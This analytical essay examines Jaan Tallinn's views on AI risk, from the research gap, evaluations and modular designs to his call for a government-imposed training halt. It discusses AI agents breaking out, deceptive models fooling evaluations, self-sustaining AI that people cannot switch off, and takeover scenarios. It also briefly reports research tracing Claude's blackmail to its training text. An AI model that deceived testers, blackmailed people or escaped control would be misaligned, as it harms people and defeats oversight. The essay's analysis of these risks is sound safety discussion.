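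He hoped for another invariant during pretraining, when he feared a model might simulate an agent that tries to break out. Such an agent would need a plan in which each step builds on the last, so Tallinn suggested working out how many sequential steps a state can evolve through before training wipes it. In the usual design, a model processes a training passage through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, and then discards its intermediate results, which leaves little room for a long plan. But when a model generates text, it reads its own output and can continue for as long as its operators let it.

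The limit has two weak points. First, training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and these carry information from one passage to the next. Second, later training stages have models write long chains of reasoning and act on them, so a guarantee about pretraining would not cover those stages. Lindsey's finding that models can solve more problems without written reasoning also suggests that a model's internal steps achieve more than they used to.

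### Modular and non-agent systems

Tallinn prefers a system made of separate parts to a single black box. Hsu, whose company attached an external memory to language models, suggested in 2024 that long-term planning could also be handled by a separate module. Tallinn liked the idea because people could inspect the module, and he noted that humans are happy to work while looking things up. He had invested in Conjecture, a company that wanted to combine less capable language models into a more predictable structure. In 2023 he was "much more positive" about its approach than about Anthropic's, because Conjecture could do its research without training the most powerful models.

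Modules make a system easier to inspect, but a combination of safe parts is not necessarily safe. Labenz raised the same problem about proofs with Dalrymple. Amazon can prove that one customer's software cannot break into another's, but Labenz struggled to see how a collection of such guarantees would make society as a whole safe.

In 2021 Tallinn also preferred AI that is not an agent and has no model of human beings. Russell had warned that software designed to get clicks changes its viewers. The warning applies to reinforcement learners in general, which are systems that learn by trying actions and collecting rewards, and Tallinn concluded that nobody should give one unconstrained contact with humans. He was keen to see AI work out biology and help eradicate diseases.

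Language models don't fit this preference well. They learn a lot about how people think because they are trained on human writing, and turning one into an agent takes little work. BabyAGI, released in spring 2023, put a language model in a loop and let it plan and carry out tasks. Its first version had about 105 lines of code. Tallinn saw such experiments as proof that people would build agents and give some of them destructive goals. A developer who releases a non-agent model therefore cannot ensure that nobody will turn it into an agent.

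Dalrymple now disagrees with Tallinn about models of humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero alarmed him because it mastered Go without learning from human games, which showed that capability could come without human values. He thinks human writing gives language models a slight lean towards good, which further training can strengthen. His evidence is largely his own conversations with models, and he admits he cannot pass it on to anyone else. But Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude's blackmail partly to what it had read about AI characters, so human writing can also teach a model bad conduct.

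### Evaluations

Tallinn has supported evaluations since at least 2023, with reservations. That year he was interested in a project at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center to find out what models could do in principle and where they were still incompetent, a project which later became METR. He wondered whether developers could replace "blind" training runs with runs tested at every iteration. In 2024 he acknowledged the criticism that evaluations are a tool for "safety washing", which lets companies look careful when they are not, but he thought it better to have evaluations than not. He would treat a test showing that a model could copy itself as a sign of danger.

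Evaluations are better at finding a model's abilities than its motives. Testers who see a model copy itself to another computer know that it can, but they learn much less from seeing it behave honestly, because a deceptive model might do the same. Amodei compared questioning a model about deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Interpretability research is therefore still needed alongside the testing Tallinn supports, despite his doubts about where that research leads.

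He also values tests that the public can see. In April 2026 he called OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models act as agents, a net positive so far, because it shows people what the latest models can do. He said most of the risks would exist without it, but nobody would see them.

Tallinn also accepts partial measures. In 2023 Labenz described two experiments that might make models less alien. One used human preferences from the start of pretraining, and the other started with a small model and enlarged it during training. Tallinn was sure that neither would guarantee safety in the long run, but he thought they might make it possible to train one more generation of models much more responsibly.

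## How he gets from the research gap to a pause

By December 2026 Tallinn no longer wanted developers to train even one more generation of models. He has not set out the whole argument in one place, but across his interviews he makes it in four steps: safety research will not catch up at the current pace; AI companies are automating their own work, which leads towards AI that people cannot switch off; no company can slow down alone; and governments therefore have to impose a halt.

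The conclusion also depends on assumptions he mostly leaves unstated. A halt helps only if governments can enforce it and researchers can use the time. AI that can operate without people threatens human survival only if it is unaligned, so the research gap matters throughout the argument.

### AI that no longer needs people

Tallinn told Manifold in April 2026 that his main worry was self-sustaining AI, his term for AI that can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. He said humans might be too slow to be useful to it, and compared their prospects to those of species that humans have driven extinct.

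When Hsu asked how this could happen, Tallinn described an AI company that automates one job after another until it has replaced even its chief executive. Nobody works there any more, but it goes on developing AI. Something similar could happen to the whole economy, with robots building and guarding the data centres while businesses increasingly serve AI systems. Data centres would take land from farms, because AI doesn't need agriculture. People who lost their jobs would matter less to the economy, which would give businesses more reason to replace the rest. Tallinn thought this scenario was easy to understand but probably unlikely, because it has too many steps.

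He replied to people who would simply switch AI off that humanity had tried that with COVID and the virus is still circulating. People can switch AI off today only because it still depends on them to maintain its hardware, and companies have an economic incentive to remove that dependence.

Tallinn's picture combines AI's ability to do research with its ability to sustain itself, and the two may arrive years apart. Research mostly requires computers, which AI already has, but to sustain itself it would also need chip factories, power stations and robots to run them. A company could automate all its research and still depend on technicians and electricity suppliers, and a court could still close it. Tallinn has said little about how long the physical infrastructure would take. He did find some hope in the possibility that an AI only just able to sustain itself might be tempted to act too early,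 presumably because a clumsy attempt would warn people while they could still respond.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence on automation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. In November, Anthropic told investors in its amended stock-market filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

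METR's finding supports Tallinn's claim that AI now helps to build AI, but outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could accelerate other developers. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest part of research to automate, because someone has already decided what to try and how to judge the result. Models that make a company's staff faster are still far from replacing them.

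Tallinn's claim that this feedback makes capabilities grow exponentially depends on how much each gain helps with the next one. A simple model of the feedback is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the capability of AI, k is a constant and p reflects how much each gain helps. Growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1. If improvements get harder to find, p might be one half, and capability would then grow roughly with the square of the elapsed time. If p is above 1, growth is faster than exponential. METR compared two periods, which is enough to detect feedback but not to work out p.

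### Why no company stops alone

Tallinn argued in the same interview that if one company slows down, the race continues without it. He recalled that Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use the lead to work on safety. The plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because talent and ideas move between companies and keep them roughly level.

This explains why leaders who acknowledge the danger carry on anyway. Tallinn is sure that many of them are sincere, but he noted that they also have a practical reason to acknowledge it, because talented researchers know that AI could get out of hand and are less willing to work for someone who dismisses the risk.

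The argument shows that companies need some outside help to stop, but how much depends on what they want. A company that would keep going whatever its rivals did will stop only if a government forces it to. A company that would gladly stop if its rivals did mainly needs proof that they have stopped. Some leaders at least describe their companies as the second kind. According to Tallinn, Amodei and Hassabis both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. In June, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. In September, Amodei said the industry needed to slow down. Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) reported his warning that a swarm of AI agents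 might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. A promise to stop if everyone else does is easy to make while nobody expects everyone else to stop, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

Their actions are better evidence. Until Anthropic held back its most capable model, Mythos, in spring 2026, Tallinn had thought it pretty clear that companies would not regulate themselves. He called Anthropic's decision, in which he had no direct part, a "serious counterexample" and hoped it would relieve the pressure on everyone else. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), although a successor came out in November. Both companies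 gave up revenue, at least for a while. But a company's own researchers can use a model that the public cannot, so such delays need not slow the feedback that Tallinn fears.

Anthropic then put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, as Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Such a small gain is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. But Tallinn has supported the project's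 work, so its estimate is not independent support for his view that companies cannot do this alone.

### From six months to an open-ended halt

The Future of Life Institute first asked for a pause in March 2023, in an open letter that Tallinn signed. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as quoted in doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies failed to pause quickly. No lab stopped training, and competition intensified, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break*.

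Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that the purpose was to give society time to react to GPT-4. He said that after an internal debate, the institute set a six-month deadline partly to make it obvious that a pause would need government intervention. He gave this explanation three years later, but it fits the letter, which already named governments as the fallback.

In spring 2024 he told Manifold that frontier experiments were "completely reckless". Yet when Hsu asked what the best five years of policy would look like, Tallinn listed six priorities from his website, and a pause was not among them:

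- Developers would train frontier models only in data centres certified to have certain safeguards, ideally in the hardware.
- Speed limits would keep AI from running too much faster than people.
- Liability laws would pass responsibility for harm back to wherever the problem was easiest to fix.
- Labels would keep people from confusing AI output with human work.
- Committees would have a power of veto, an idea he called more complicated and did not explain.
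- Global off-switches would let people keep some control if things went badly wrong.

A critic later told him that companies would find loopholes in most of these, and that supposedly independent boards had repeatedly failed to restrain AI developers. Tallinn answered that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update. Two of the ideas are still useful for the halt he now demands, because a government enforcing it would need to inspect data centres and be able to shut them down.

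In October 2025 he signed another statement from the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The first condition gives alignment research a definite task, although someone would have to decide when scientists agree. The ban would also leave developers free to train anything short of superintelligence, and they cannot be sure before a training run how capable the model will be.

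Tallinn's December 2026 demand avoids that difficulty by covering training in general. On the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, he said that AI was helping to build more AI and "that process needs to stop", Dina reported. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026), he wants governments to temporarily halt the training of new models while they and researchers develop stronger safeguards and study the risks. Existing models could stay in use. Press accounts of the interview do not give a length for the halt or a test for ending it, or make clear whether small models would be exempt.

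The effect of a moratorium on training would depend heavily on how it defined training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that a limit on this measure alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be riskier. Dina noted that, on OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902 (lower is better), but the measure misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A moratorium that covered only pretraining would likewise leave reinforcement learning unrestricted.

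According to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026), Tallinn told the BBC that governments had done little in practice, but he saw progress in the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. The decision shows that a government that favours light regulation can still overrule a developer, but blocking a release does not stop the developer from training the next model.

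### From research grants to public pressure

In 2024, as his demands grew, Tallinn told Manifold that he was switching from supporting safety research, which he had done for over a decade, to "more direct action". He meant finding competent groups to develop approaches such as provable safety or to advance legislation on frontier AI. Part of this was still research, but he now wanted it to produce constraints that somebody could impose. He had also joined a United Nations advisory body on AI.

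For a while he concentrated on legislators, directly or through the Future of Life Institute. By April 2026 he admitted that this had not gone far with the current US administration, and he was trying instead to build public demand for rules. People in the West tell pollsters that AI is bad, he said, but they don't mention AI when asked what is bad in general, so politicians feel little pressure. He also rejected using campaigns about more familiar worries, such as jobs, to reduce the risk of extinction as a side effect. He thought campaigners should say what worries them, though he wanted a broader coalition than the unusual, self-selected people in AI safety.

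His grants suggest that he added policy work without giving up research. In one round he gave $424,000 to Global Shield and $364,000 to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which both work on policy, and $383,000 to FAR AI, which does technical safety research. His donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, more than the $42 million he had pledged. About half of his giving does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list, so the list is not enough to determine how much the balance between policy and research has changed.

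Tallinn rarely says how likely he thinks catastrophe is, because he fears self-fulfilling prophecies. In April 2026 he gave Manifold a figure of about 80 percent, but only for a world in which he stopped working on AI risk completely and spent his time on something like dancing. If he thinks his work helps, his estimate for the actual world must be lower, but he did not say by how much.

### Objections to a halt

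Many people first object that China would continue. Tallinn replied in 2026 that a halt does need international coordination, and that the Chinese government has said it is open to this. He admitted he could not tell what lay behind its reasonable-sounding words. Hsu, who had just visited AI researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, found them less convinced that AGI was near. But Hsu thought the Chinese government, which is used to directing the country's companies, could restrain those companies fairly easily once it saw the danger. Daily Baltic reported that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has also called cooperation with China necessary to keep control of AI.

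Amodei would combine pressure on China with negotiation. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes his proposals for chip export controls, tighter security at American labs, and a deal that would include a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development. Tallinn thinks the race is mostly an American one, which suggests that a short halt in the United States, though not a long one, could gain time even without China.

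Verifying a pause may be harder than persuading people to agree to one. The Journal reported in June 2026 that Anthropic considered the problem harder than verifying nuclear arms control, because training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. In 2019 Tallinn pointed out that satellites can see large data centres. But if existing models stay in use during a pause, those data centres will keep running, and inspectors will have to determine from inside whether the chips are running those models or training a new one.

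Tallinn offers human cloning and nuclear weapons as evidence that people can restrain a technology. Cloning is a weak comparison, since no country feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage from it. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison but a less encouraging one. Hsu pointed out in 2024 that deadly tests had not stopped the arms race, and that it slowed only when governments thought slowing down was in their own interest. Tallinn said then that he had no easy answers. He expected each new AI release to use up some of civilisation's remaining time but also to strengthen its resolve.

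Another objection is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Under Tallinn's proposal they would keep today's models, and Kutasov and colleagues did most of their useful work on smaller ones. Researchers could spend years working on faults they can already observe. They could also work on theory for models more capable than their supervisors, but they could not test their methods on such a model because nobody would be allowed to train one.

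A halt could also make progress jump when it ends. If chip makers kept up their output and the largest possible training run grew fourfold a year, developers could begin again after two years with a run 16 times as large. Companies could meanwhile use existing models to invent better training methods, which is part of the process that Tallinn wants to stop. The halt would still gain time, because the new model would arrive no earlier than it would have without one. But developers would skip the intermediate models whose faults might have warned them. Governments could reduce this danger by also limiting chip production, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Tallinn has not addressed this objection in his Manifold interviews.

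The last objection is that Tallinn's own investments may have fed the race he wants to end. He told Manifold in 2024 that he tries not to accelerate AI companies and is always a small investor, which is hard to reconcile with his having led Anthropic's first funding round. He has called the criticism fair. Besides his old argument that such companies would raise the money anyway, he says that his profits pay for safety work, which the world needs most if AI advances quickly. Wei Dai declined to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans. Tallinn had the same worry, and he concedes that investors known for caring about safety may have helped the company recruit, but he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused. Before Anthropic went public, he also admitted that his policy of investing first and donating the proceeds later does not work well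 if very little time is left, because he cannot easily sell stakes in start-ups.
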